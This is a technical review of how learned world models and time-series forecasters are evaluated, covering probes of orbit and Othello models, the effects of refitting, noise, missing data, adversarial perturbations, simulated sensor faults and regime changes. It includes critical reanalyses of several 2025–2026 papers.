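The only mistake is the prediction for RS in the second row. Walks that end at the same position get the same prediction in 7 of 8 comparisons, so R-IB is 0.875. Walks that end at different positions get different predictions in 6 of 16 comparisons, so D-IB is 0.375. A perfect model would score 1 on R-IB but only 0.5 on D-IB, because the two positions share a label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which would make both scores here 0.75.

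As with compression and distinction, an evaluator needs both scores, because a model that gives every walk the same label gets a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random gets a perfect D-IB after rescaling.

For numerical states, such as positions and velocities, the evaluator measures how close the model's predictions for two sequences are across all the datasets. The evaluator then compares the model with an oracle, a simple learning method that receives the true states and fits the same datasets. If the model extrapolates from the states, it should make similar predictions for two sequences when the oracle does.

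### Accurate orbits and poor forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and used the bins as tokens. When the model forecast new orbits one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times lower than that of repeating the last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times lower.

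The probe used 100 datasets of 100 examples each, whose labels were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The refitted models often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers then refitted the model to predict the force on the planets of our solar system, with labels for 1% of the points on each orbit. Its predictions were poor, but an oracle that averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

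In a larger experiment, they refitted the model to the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, plus two points from each of 1,000 test systems. A program then searched for a formula that matched the model's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and three of the formulas did not contain the distance. It found Newton's law all five times when it was given the oracle's predictions instead.

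The formulas are good evidence that the model's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the model behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. All five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, so one inaccurate set of predictions could have produced all five formulas. The oracle's success shows that the search works on good predictions, but not that it gives stable results on bad ones.

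The oracle also had an unfair advantage because it knew the masses, but this doesn't explain the failure. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier star, so even an ideal predictor couldn't work out the mass from positions alone. But the forces for our solar system were scaled so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass. Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, and that model failed too.

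They tried a smaller version of the test on three language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions in five solar systems and ten force values per system, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor. These models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### Lines, Othello and transfer to new tasks

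Vafa and colleagues also tested five architectures on walks along a line and on Othello. With five positions on the line, every model's most likely next move was always legal, but the transformer had the lowest probe scores. Its R-IB was 0.48 and its D-IB was 0.68, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for the LSTM.

For Othello, they compared each pretrained model with an untrained one that started from random parameters. They also trained both on new tasks that depend only on the board, such as predicting which player has more tiles. In this table, each arrow goes from the untrained model's number to the pretrained model's.

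| Architecture | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on "who has more tiles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (simple recurrent network) | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |

Pretraining helped the transformer greatly on the new task, but the model's R-IB stayed the same and its D-IB fell, so the probe failed to detect this benefit.

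Vafa and colleagues say that models with better probe scores transfer better to new tasks. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which is higher for better scores, and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 with accuracy on three tasks. However, they omit the signs of these correlations. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten models gives almost the same numbers, but negative, which means that models with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the new tasks.

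The ratio itself is part of the problem, because it becomes very large when a model's guesses are nearly random. It is about 23 for the untrained RNN and below 5 for every other model. But the correlations stay negative even without that model. R-IB by itself rises with accuracy, with correlations of 0.53, 0.59 and 0.77, so it may be the more useful score.

### Grouping states by their legal moves

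The models may extrapolate from only the part of the state that determines which moves are legal next, rather than from the full state. To test this, Vafa and colleagues split D-IB into pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All five architectures had a lower D-IB for pairs with the same legal moves, in both Othello and the walks. When the researchers refitted models to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves.

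This is a plausible result of training on next moves, since a model can predict them well without distinguishing boards that have the same legal moves. But states with the same legal moves may also be alike in other ways. On a line with five positions, the three in the middle share the same legal moves and are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs with different legal moves are on average 2.3 steps apart. A model that only confused nearby positions would show a similar gap, so a better test would compare pairs that are equally far apart.

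### Whether refitting destroys what the model knew

A model could also fail the probe because refitting damages it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Observer Effect in World Models* by repeating the orbit experiment. They kept the pretrained model's parameters fixed and fitted a linear formula to predict the force from its internal activations. They compared this method with two kinds of refitting on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits.

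| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear readout from the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear readout from the fixed model | 0.91 |
| Refitting only the last layer | 0.65 |
| Refitting the whole model | 0.05 |

Refitting the whole model also made speed and distance harder to read from its activations. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow refitting data, in which every labelled orbit was around a star of the same mass. Narrow data could also explain the poor force predictions in our own solar system, but not the strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after refitting on thousands of systems with different stars.

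The readout is also weaker evidence of Newtonian knowledge than it seems. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

An accurate forecast of the next position therefore almost determines the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Any good forecaster should contain something close to the force, however it makes its predictions, so the readout doesn't show that the model uses this information or could apply it to another task.

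Refitting can also make a bad model look good. In a simulation of exploding stars, the pretrained models predicted poorly, and readouts of the energy from them had correlations of about 0.2 at best. Refitting a whole model raised the correlation to 0.71, evidently because the model learned the task from the new labels. Refitting isn't always destructive, though. In a simulation of turbulent gas, it gave a correlation of 0.81, close to the readout's 0.83.

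Probe scores can also depend on how many labelled examples are used for refitting. On Othello, raising the number from 10 to 500 increased the transformer's D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85 and lowered its R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58. Extending refitting from 50 to 500 steps barely changed its scores. An evaluator should therefore report probe scores for several dataset sizes.

### Whether the input encoding hides the geometry

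Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the orbit model receives its input. Each of the 7,000 coordinate bins starts training with its own random list of numbers, so the model has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the released model, a linear formula could recover the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only about 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and points on a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds.

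They measured how this map develops in small transformers trained on sine waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the shortfall was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. Using fewer bins helped much more than making the lists of numbers longer.

A poor map doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning the law of gravity, because later layers can combine information that isn't linear in the input. Internò and colleagues could read the force well from a deep layer of their orbit model. Liu and colleagues argue that the model needs accurate distances to calculate forces, but they go too far in calling a poor map a "deal breaker".

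Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had found that they worked worse than bins. Liu and colleagues found that the likely reason was that small errors grew quickly when the model ran on its own output, sometimes sending the predicted planet into the sun. When they added noise to the context during training, the model became more stable and forecast better than the models with bins at every amount of training data they tried.

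### Ellipses or forces

Even with continuous coordinates, what the model learned depended on the length of its context. With a context of 100 positions, a linear readout recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the long-context model Keplerian, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and the short-context model Newtonian.

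The Keplerian model forecast more accurately, so a developer who chose between the two models by held-out error would pick the one that represents force less precisely.

The two-position model worked partly because the data were simple. Every star had the same mass, so the planet's position alone determined its acceleration. In the original data the stars had different masses, so a model would need at least a third position to infer the star's pull. Liu and colleagues also didn't refit their models to a new task, so their results don't show that a short context would help a model pass the probe.

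Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, refitted models with changed inputs. They trained transformers on 100,000 orbits, again using 7,000 bins, and refitted them with 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted force by its cosine similarity with the true direction.

The ordinary model averaged a cosine of 0.337 over eight planets and two time steps. A model that used positions relative to the star, and also learned to predict how its internal state changes as a planet moves, averaged 0.544 and did better in 13 of 16 cases. The inputs and the training objective therefore seem to affect how well a model adapts, although each result comes from a single pretraining run. A cosine of 0.544 still corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, and the model that adapted best was not the best at forecasting orbits.

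These studies omit an important control, refitting a model that already computes forces, such as the two-position model of Liu and colleagues. The oracle can't replace it, because the oracle is a different learning method that receives the true state. If the two-position model also failed after refitting, the original orbit model's failure on the probe would reflect the effects of refitting more than what the model had learned.

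## Corrupting the data a forecaster receives

The models in the last three sections received an accurate history, but forecasters in use often don't, because meters drift, sensors freeze and connections fail. An evaluator can imitate these problems by corrupting the history while keeping the original target, then measure how much worse the forecast becomes.

### Random noise

The simplest damage is independent random noise in every reading. Its effect is easy to calculate if the forecast is a weighted sum of past readings, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Noise with variance σ² then raises the mean squared error by

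σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + ...).

Adding independent, zero-mean noise with variance σ² to each reading raises the expected squared error by σ² for a forecaster that repeats yesterday's reading, but by σ² / 10 for one that averages the same hour over ten days. A noise test therefore mainly measures how widely a model spreads its weight across past readings. It reveals little about faults that push many readings in the same direction, because averaging largely cancels independent errors but not shared ones.

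Papers that introduce a new forecasting model often test it on corrupted data. For example, *Rethinking Patch Based Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Semantic Structured Partitioning* (2026) adds noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.9, and reports that the error rises for every model but least for the new one. This is a reasonable check for a model that will use data from noisy sensors, although the developers choose both the noise and the models used for comparison.

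Noise can even improve a forecasting score. In *Diversified Scaling Inference in Time Series Foundation Models*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained forecasters many altered copies of each context, some with added noise or gaps, to get more varied forecasts. With enough copies, the best of these forecasts can be closer to the truth than the best of the same number made from the original context. But picking the best forecast for this score requires the true answer, which nobody has when making a real forecast. Taking the median doesn't require the true answer, but Hua and colleagues say it doesn't bring comparable gains.

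### Missing values

To test a model on missing data, the evaluator must first decide what to put in place of each missing reading. Some models accept a marker that means "missing", while others need a number. The semantic partitioning paper fills its gaps with zeros. In standardised data, the average is zero, so a missing reading filled this way looks the same as a real, average one.

When readings are missing, a model may do badly because it has lost information or because its training data had no gaps. *Structured Latent Space Modeling over Multi-Scale Temporal Patches* (2026) separates these causes by running the test twice, first with a model trained on complete data and then with one trained on data with the same share of gaps as the test data. The second model lost much less accuracy, so part of the first model's loss came from training without gaps. Other changes to training can also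 help. With 30% of the readings missing, the method in *From Observations to States* (2026) reduced the mean squared error of PatchTST, a transformer, from 0.504 to 0.476.

Many pretrained forecasters are designed to accept missing values. *$t_0$* (2026) tests three of them on twelve datasets: its own model t0-alpha, Amazon's Chronos-2, and TiRex. The evaluators removed between 10% and 75% of the context, as scattered readings or in continuous blocks, with the same gaps for every model. They measured error with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the true value. This table shows the error as a multiple of the error on the complete context.

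| Gaps | Model | 10% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | t0-alpha | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| Scattered | Chronos-2 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Scattered | TiRex | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Blocks | t0-alpha | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| Blocks | Chronos-2 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Blocks | TiRex | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

The models performed fairly well, considering how much data they lost. Chronos-2 did best, partly because it forecast all the series in a dataset together and could use surviving readings from one series to make up for gaps in another. Scattered gaps did more harm than continuous blocks of missing readings, which surprised the researchers. They attribute this to the way the models process readings in patches of consecutive values, since scattered gaps damage every patch while a block leaves most patches complete.

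The effect on individual datasets varied widely around these averages. When the evaluators removed 75% of the readings at scattered points, the error on a series of COVID-19 deaths rose to between 4.4 and 6.5 times its normal value, while the error on high-frequency operational data barely changed. The error on the COVID-19 series also depended on more than the number of readings left. Its full history had 182 readings, so removing 75% left about 45. When the evaluators instead gave t0-alpha only the latest 64 readings, in an unbroken run, its error was 22% lower than with the full history.

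Random gaps are unrelated to the values they hide, unlike the sensor failures during Winter Storm Uri, which were linked to record demand. A model could do well in the test above and still fail in such a storm.

### Worst-case changes

Random damage shows what a typical disturbance does. An adversarial attack instead searches for the most harmful change within a size limit. For a weighted sum in which no reading may change by more than ε, the largest possible change in the forecast is

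ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + ...).

With 100 weights of 0.01, this is ε. Random noise with a standard deviation of ε would typically move the same forecast by only 0.1ε. The attack is stronger because it pushes every reading in the direction that does the most harm.

There is no such simple formula for a neural network, so the attacker has to search. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six pretrained forecasters on eight datasets. In outline, they looked for the change δ that solves

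maximise loss(f(x + δ), y),

where x is the context, f is the forecaster and y is its original forecast, since an attacker doesn't know the future. At most a share r of the readings may change, and none by more than a set limit.

Their main search method, projected gradient descent, uses the model's internal calculations to find whether raising or lowering each reading increases the loss. It changes the readings slightly in that direction, cuts back any change above the limit, and repeats this 300 times. They also used SimBA, which needs only the model's outputs. It tries random changes and keeps those that push the forecast further from the original.

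On solar power data, an attack using projected gradient descent raised TimesFM's error to about 50 times its normal value. The same attack roughly doubled Moirai's error and raised the errors of two other models by 34% and 65%. TimesFM's normal error was 36% of the average true value, so its error under attack was about 18 times that average. The relative increase therefore wasn't large just because the normal error was tiny, which Zhang and colleagues warn can happen.

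However, the changes were larger than the paper's word "minimal" suggests. The results are averaged over several limits on the size of each change. If the data were standardised, the largest limit let the attacker change every reading by a full standard deviation. The published formula also multiplies the limit by the variance of the context instead of its standard deviation. If the experiments followed this formula, even the smallest limit, 0.25, would have allowed changes of 25 in a series with a standard deviation of 10.

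A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe. Projected gradient descent raised the error of one model, TimeMoE, by 4% to 81%, depending on the dataset. SimBA had less information but raised the error more on all eight datasets, by 37% to 160%. The gradient method must therefore have missed harmful changes within its limits.

The models were most sensitive to the latest readings, which agrees with Ledolter's much earlier finding for ARIMA. This helps in deciding which data to protect from tampering. But worst-case tests provide little information about ordinary faults, because the errors from a broken sensor aren't chosen to do the most harm.

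### Simulated sensor faults

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, simulate eight faults that engineers have documented in real sensors:

- Wrong values: a constant offset of up to 0.75 standard deviations, weakened fluctuations, noise, or a single spike of up to 7.5 standard deviations.
- Wrong timing: a stretched or compressed part of the history.
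- Lost data: a sensor that freezes at one reading, or a gap of up to half the context.

They applied one fault at a time at a random severity. Except for the gap, each fault affected at most half of the eligible sensors. For each forecaster, they reported the error on clean data, the error under its most harmful fault, and the ratio between the two. An evaluator needs all three, because a forecaster can have a low ratio and still be inaccurate.

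The most accurate forecaster on clean data was often not the most accurate under faults. On road traffic, PatchTST had the lowest clean error, but ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had a lower error under its worst fault. Faults increased Chronos-2's error by a larger proportion than any other forecaster's on road traffic and electricity transformer data. On air quality, the proportional increase was small, but even Chronos-2's clean error was no better than that of a forecaster that repeats the last reading. On wind power, its clean error was worse than that forecaster's.

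The most harmful type of fault depended on the task as well as the model. Lost data did the most harm when forecasters predicted all seven transformer measurements four days ahead. When they predicted only the oil temperature from the same inputs, wrong values did the most harm to every forecaster.

Windmann and colleagues also tested reversible instance normalization, which rescales the context using its mean and spread, then undoes the rescaling on the forecast. Similar rescaling helped Chronos-2 and TimesFM with weekend traffic, but it can carry a false level into the forecast. If a fault adds 20 to half of the context, the average rises by 10, and undoing the rescaling adds that 10 to the forecast. On road traffic, adding the technique to four architectures reduced their mean squared error by an average of 0.063 on clean data but raised it by 0.071 under the worst fault. It also raised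 the average error under the worst fault on the other three datasets.

The researchers chose the fault sizes partly to make comparing datasets easy, so the results don't show how often a forecaster would fail in use. The researchers recommend testing a model on faults recorded in the system where it will run.

### Four structured faults

*TS-Fault* tests more complicated events that unfold over time and across several variables. Zhao and colleagues compared 21 forecasters, from simple statistical methods to TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai. They used four datasets from electricity transformers, one of electricity load with 321 variables, and one of weather. Each forecaster received 336 readings and predicted the next 96. The researchers trained the neural networks on each dataset for at most ten passes and used the pretrained forecasters as released.

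They constructed four kinds of fault:

- Shock: a spike, a short burst or a temporary shift in one variable, which they then move, stretch or compress in time.
- Broken links: an event that affects several related variables, but with the wrong delay, strength or direction in some of them.
- Regime change: a new trend, seasonal pattern and noise level that start near the end of the context, with blocks of missing readings around the change.
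- Cascade: a sensor that drifts, saturates, freezes or gives only coarse readings. Its error spreads to other variables after a delay, and these then lose readings too.

The researchers scored each stretch of the context on four criteria: whether the series changes its behaviour there, whether it is close to a seasonal peak or trough, how much it fluctuates, and how much a reference model's forecast changes if the stretch is hidden. They then placed the fault in one of the highest-scoring stretches rather than at random. For regime changes, they chose a switching point near the end of the context. The results therefore describe faults at moments when they were likely to do more harm, and the average fault would probably do less.

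Each kind of fault has five severities. For a regime change, the severity depends on the size of the change, the amount of missing data, how close the change is to the forecast and how closely the gaps in the data coincide with the change. Six datasets, four faults and five severities make 120 configurations. Each configuration has 20 pairs, and each pair consists of a clean context and a damaged copy with the same target.

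The main measure is the error ratio,

mean squared error with the fault / mean squared error without it.

A ratio of 1 means the fault did no harm, and Zhao and colleagues count a ratio of at least 10 as a catastrophic failure. The table shows eight of the 21 forecasters. N-BEATS is a neural network built from simple layers, iTransformer applies attention across variables, the GRU is a recurrent network similar to the LSTM, and the TCN is a convolutional network. Naive repeats the last reading. The last four columns give the median percentage increase in error for each kind of fault.

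| Forecaster | Clean error | Error with faults | Shock | Broken links | Regime change | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.59 | 6 | 0 | 15,300 | 465 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 8 | 1 | 87,200 | 10,200 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.16 | 11 | 2 | 38,000 | 3,400 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 3 | 0 | 69,000 | 5,800 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 23 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
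| TCN | 0.874 | 7.389 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 57 |
| Naive | 1.238 | 129.5 | 0 | 0 | 27,400 | 2,100 |

Shocks and broken links raised the median error by at most 18% for any of the 21 forecasters. The other two faults, regime changes and cascades, caused all 884 catastrophic failures. Regime changes caused 537, in 86% of the combinations of forecaster and configuration, and cascades caused 347, in 56% of combinations.

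Zhao and colleagues ranked the forecasters by error on clean data and by median percentage increase in error. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.544, so the more accurate forecasters tended to rank as less robust. They conclude that choosing a forecaster by its clean error can favour the one most likely to fail in use. They also call the pretrained forecasters accurate but fragile, since TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had the three highest errors under faults. Newer versions, such as TimesFM 3.0 and Chronos-2, may behave differently.

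These conclusions depend heavily on the design of the test. The objections below come from analyzing the published method and numbers. Any other paper that supports an objection is named alongside it.

### Regime changes that vanish from the target

In the regime test, the context may show an electricity grid entering emergency operation, but the target is still the original future, in which the emergency never happened. A forecaster that detects the new regime and continues it therefore gets a very large error. As in the earlier demand example, the same forecast could have been excellent if the target had changed too.

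Zhao and colleagues keep the target clean to test only whether a forecaster can recover the true future from a damaged history. This makes sense if a faulty meter is reporting a false trend. It doesn't fit their description of the fault as a change in the process that generates the data, because a real change would normally continue into the target. The cascade test has a similar problem, because they describe the first fault as altering the true state of other variables but leave those variables' targets unchanged.

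Windmann and colleagues also keep their targets clean, so they leave process changes and cascades out of their benchmark. They argue that such events need a different target or a model of the whole system.

It is also unclear how a forecaster could tell that the new regime is false. *The Simulacrum* (2026) proposes a way of pretraining forecasters that generates a clean series and then adds outliers, gaps, level shifts or other faults with assumed probabilities. A forecaster trained this way can learn how likely a sudden shift is to be a fault, and the best forecast depends on that probability, as in the demand example. Without such information, even an ideal predictor might follow the false regime and fail.

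The regime test can therefore show that a forecaster follows a false trend, but not how well it adapts to a real one. The next section covers tests in which the process itself changes.

### Why the naive forecaster fails too

Regime changes raised the naive forecaster's error by 27,400%. This method learns nothing from data, so it must have failed because its last reading was wrong.

Its results also show roughly how wrong that reading was. Its error averaged 129.5 over the four faults. Shocks and broken links had almost no effect on it, so the average for regime changes and cascades must be about 258. The last reading must then have been off by about 16 (the square root of 258), compared with a normal forecast error of about 1.1. The same calculation gives about 5 even at the mildest severity. If the data are standardised, as is usual for these datasets, these numbers are standard deviations.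 The largest constant offset in the tests by Windmann and colleagues was 0.75.

Such faults may occur, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed theirs without using incident records. The benchmark doesn't show how often a forecaster would encounter a disturbance of this size, or how the 21 forecasters would compare under a much smaller one.

The naive forecaster's failure also casts doubt on their explanation for why pretrained models are fragile. They suggest that these models rely on strong assumptions learned in training, such as that series are smooth and periodic, and can't recover when a fault breaks those patterns. But the naive forecaster makes no such assumptions and failed in much the same way. A strong assumption that the series would return to its usual level would have helped in this test.

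A simpler explanation is that pretrained forecasters follow the level of the recent data. According to Zhang and colleagues, TimesFM and Moirai use reversible instance normalization and Chronos scales each context by its mean, so all three can carry a false level into the forecast. Under faults, the three models' errors were 18% to 28% higher than the naive forecaster's, a much smaller disadvantage than it appears from the percentages in the table.

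### Whether the LSTM is robust or unresponsive

A forecaster that always predicts the training average would have an error ratio of 1 under every fault, because it ignores the context. By this measure it would be more robust than all the neural networks in the study, though useless for most purposes. The LSTM's ratio could be low for a similar reason, if it makes little use of the context.

On clean data, the LSTM's error was 0.733, lower than the 0.905 of a seasonal naive forecast, so it does learn something useful. But its forecasts may respond only weakly to the context. In a standard LSTM, every number in the summary of the series lies between −1 and 1. If the output layer is a weighted sum of these numbers, the forecast can't leave a fixed range, no matter how extreme the input is. This limit would protect the LSTM from a false reading 16 standard deviations away, but would also stop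 it from following a real change of that size. Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that the summary dilutes the fault by smoothing it. They didn't test either explanation.

A recurrent network can be both stable and accurate. In tests by Windmann and colleagues, the GRU, whose summary has the same limits, had the lowest error on air quality both with and without faults, and the lowest error under faults on wind power. On one of the transformer datasets that *TS-Fault* also uses, faults increased the GRU's error by the smallest proportion, but its error without faults was 0.664, compared with 0.431 for PatchTST. A simple linear model had the lowest error under faults on that dataset.

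Two further tests could show how much the LSTM uses its context. The evaluator could replace the context with one from an unrelated period, which should do a lot of harm if the LSTM depends on it. They could also repeat the regime test with a target that continues the new regime. If the LSTM still predicts the old level, its stability is a weakness in that situation. (The section on deciding when to rely on a model returns to the choice between the LSTM and N-BEATS.)

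### How the error ratio can create a negative correlation

Suppose a fault adds 50 to every forecaster's mean squared error. A forecaster with a clean error of 0.5 then has an error ratio of 101, and one with a clean error of 1 has a ratio of 51. The more accurate forecaster looks about twice as fragile, although the fault added the same error to both. Across all 21 forecasters, the rankings by clean accuracy and by robustness would have a correlation of −1.

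On the dataset with 321 variables, the error ratio was 2,090 for TimesFM and 85 for the naive forecaster. But TimesFM's error under faults was only 25% higher, at 214 compared with 171. Nearly all of the gap between the ratios comes from the models' errors on clean data, which were about 0.1 for TimesFM and 2 for the naive forecaster.

The number of variables doesn't explain the extreme ratios on this dataset, though Zhao and colleagues attribute them to its many closely related variables. TimesFM's error under faults was higher, at 234, on one of the transformer datasets, which has only seven variables.

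They do warn that the ratio is sensitive to small clean errors, and they report the absolute increase as well. Their robustness ranking uses each forecaster's median percentage increase, to limit the influence of a few extreme configurations. However, the percentages are still divided by clean error, and the median barely reflects how bad the severe failures were. Half of the configurations contain shocks or broken links, which did little harm, and the other half contain regime changes or cascades, which usually did a lot, so the median falls near the boundary between the two halves. The TCN ranks first for robustness, ahead of the LSTM, even though regime changes raised its error by 900% and the LSTM's by 9%. The naive forecaster ranks fourth.

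The correlation with clean error is about +0.05, instead of −0.544, when the forecasters are ranked by their published error under faults, and about +0.04 when they are ranked by the absolute increase in error. So in this benchmark, clean error is almost useless for predicting which forecaster will have the lowest error under faults. This is an important warning for anyone choosing a forecaster by its clean error, but it doesn't show that accurate forecasters are more fragile.

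### Why broken links did so little harm

Breaking the links between variables raised the median error by at most 3% for any forecaster. The forecasters may hardly use these links, or the fault may have been too small or in the wrong place. The design of the fault supports the second explanation, because the fault adds an artificial event to every affected variable, and a large enough event should also disturb forecasters that treat each variable separately.

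The naive forecaster's median increase was 0% for both shocks and broken links, so these faults usually left the last reading intact. Regime changes and cascades continue to the end of the context, where forecasters are most sensitive. The four faults therefore differ in size, duration and position as well as type. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference in harm to whether a fault affects only the observations or also the underlying process, but their experiment can't separate this from the other differences.

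The forecasters' rankings with and without faults had correlations of 0.925 for shocks and 0.952 for broken links, but the faults barely changed the errors, so the rankings had little room to change. Their results therefore don't show that error on clean data is a reliable guide to error when only the observations are faulty. Windmann and colleagues used stronger sensor faults, and the most accurate forecaster on clean data was often not the most accurate under faults.

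An evaluator could check whether links between variables matter by replacing the history of all but one variable with data from another period. If the forecast for the remaining variable hardly changes, even for a model such as iTransformer, then breaking the links in that dataset cannot do much harm to the forecast. To compare kinds of fault fairly, the evaluator could give a shock and a false regime the same average size over the same final readings. Zhao and colleagues have published their fault generator, so other researchers could run both checks.

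## Changing the process that generates the data

The fault tests left the true future unchanged, so a forecaster did best by ignoring the disturbance. When the process that generates the series changes, the correct forecast changes too, and a forecaster that ignores this will stay wrong for as long as the change lasts.

### Simulating a change

An evaluator can build an hourly series from a few parts:

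x(t) = level + trend × t + season(t) + σ × e(t).

Here season(t) repeats every 24 hours, e(t) is random noise with a variance of 1, and σ sets its strength. To simulate a regime change, the evaluator alters one part from a chosen hour onwards and keeps the same values of e(t). If the trend rises from 0 to 0.5 per hour, the new series matches the old one up to the change, then is 0.5 higher after one hour and 5 higher after ten. The library by Sprangers and colleagues can change the level, trend or variance of a series in this way, and can also draw the noise from distributions with more extreme values.

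The part of the process that changes determines what the test can reveal. A large jump in level shows up in one or two readings, while a slight change in trend may take dozens to stand out from the noise. A change in σ doesn't move the best single-value forecast, so the evaluator has to check the model's predicted ranges to see whether the model adapted.

The ideal predictor should have the same information as the model. A predictor that knows when the change happened can discard the old readings immediately, while one that doesn't has to work out from the data whether anything has changed.

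### Reacting quickly or ignoring noise

Suppose a series has a constant level and noise with a variance of 1, and the level then jumps by 3 and stays there. A forecaster predicts the average of the last n readings. Its mean squared error k readings after the jump is

1 + 1/n + 9 × (1 − k/n)², for k up to n.

The 1/n term comes from noise in the average, and the last term comes from readings that still reflect the old level. The table's last two columns give the long-run average error if such jumps occur every 100 or every 1,000 readings.

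| Readings averaged (n) | Long after a jump | 0 readings after | 2 readings after | 5 readings after | Jump every 100 | Jump every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 10.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 10.20 | 4.44 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 10.05 | 8.34 | 6.11 | 1.70 | 1.11 |

Averaging 20 readings is the worst choice if jumps are frequent and the best if they are rare. *Position* (2026), a critique of universal pretrained forecasters, proposes judging models mainly by time-to-recovery, the number of steps until the error returns to its pre-break level. The three forecasters take 2, 5 and 20 steps to recover. The first ranks best on this measure even when jumps are so rare that it has the highest average error, so time-to-recovery is informative only alongside the error in stable periods.

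An ideal predictor can partly avoid the trade-off by calculating the probability of a jump. Suppose the old level was 0 and there is a 1% chance that the level has just jumped to 3. A reading of y multiplies the odds of a jump by e^(3y − 4.5). A reading of 1.5 leaves them unchanged. A reading of 3 raises the probability of a jump to 48%, so the best forecast is 1.4. A second reading of 3 raises the probability to 99% and the forecast to almost 3. This predictor follows a real jump within two readings and barely reacts to ordinary noise, but it requires the size and frequency of jumps as inputs.

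### Transformers trained on regime changes

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers can learn to adapt this well. Each sequence had 30 input-output pairs. The output was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and at some point the weights switched to new, unrelated values. The switch came anywhere from the 10th to the 20th pair in training, but always at the 12th in the 5,000 test sequences, so a model couldn't do well by guessing the middle of the range.

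The researchers trained four versions of the model with different information about the change point. One received it in advance, one just after the change, one received only the range of possible points, and one received no information.

They compared the first version with a predictor that estimates the weights from the current regime's data only. For the versions that didn't know the date, they used Bayesian model averaging, which makes a separate prediction for every possible change point k and combines them:

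forecast = sum over k of (probability of a change at k) × (prediction if the change was at k).

The jump example above is the same calculation with only two possibilities.

The model given the date of the change had the lowest error even before it, because the other models' predictions had to allow for a change that might already have happened. At the change, its error rose to about that of a model with no data, which was unavoidable because the new weights were unrelated to the old ones. The other models still applied the old weights, and their errors were almost ten times as large. The model told of the change afterwards caught up one step later, while those that were never told needed several more pairs. The transformers' error curves closely followed those of ideal predictors with the same information.

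The results were similar for sequences of 40 states in which each state depended on the one before. In another variant, the new weights were roughly the old ones with their signs reversed. Here the model that was given the date learned to reuse the old data, as an ideal predictor would, instead of discarding them.

This is good evidence that a transformer can learn near-ideal adaptation when its training data contain the right kind of change, but weak evidence about pretrained forecasters in general, because every training sequence contained exactly one change within a narrow range. Dudley and colleagues acknowledge that even the model with no information could therefore learn when to expect the change. They didn't test sequences with no change, two changes or a change outside the range. They also prove that some transformer can approximate Bayesian model averaging as closely as desired,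 but not that training will find it.

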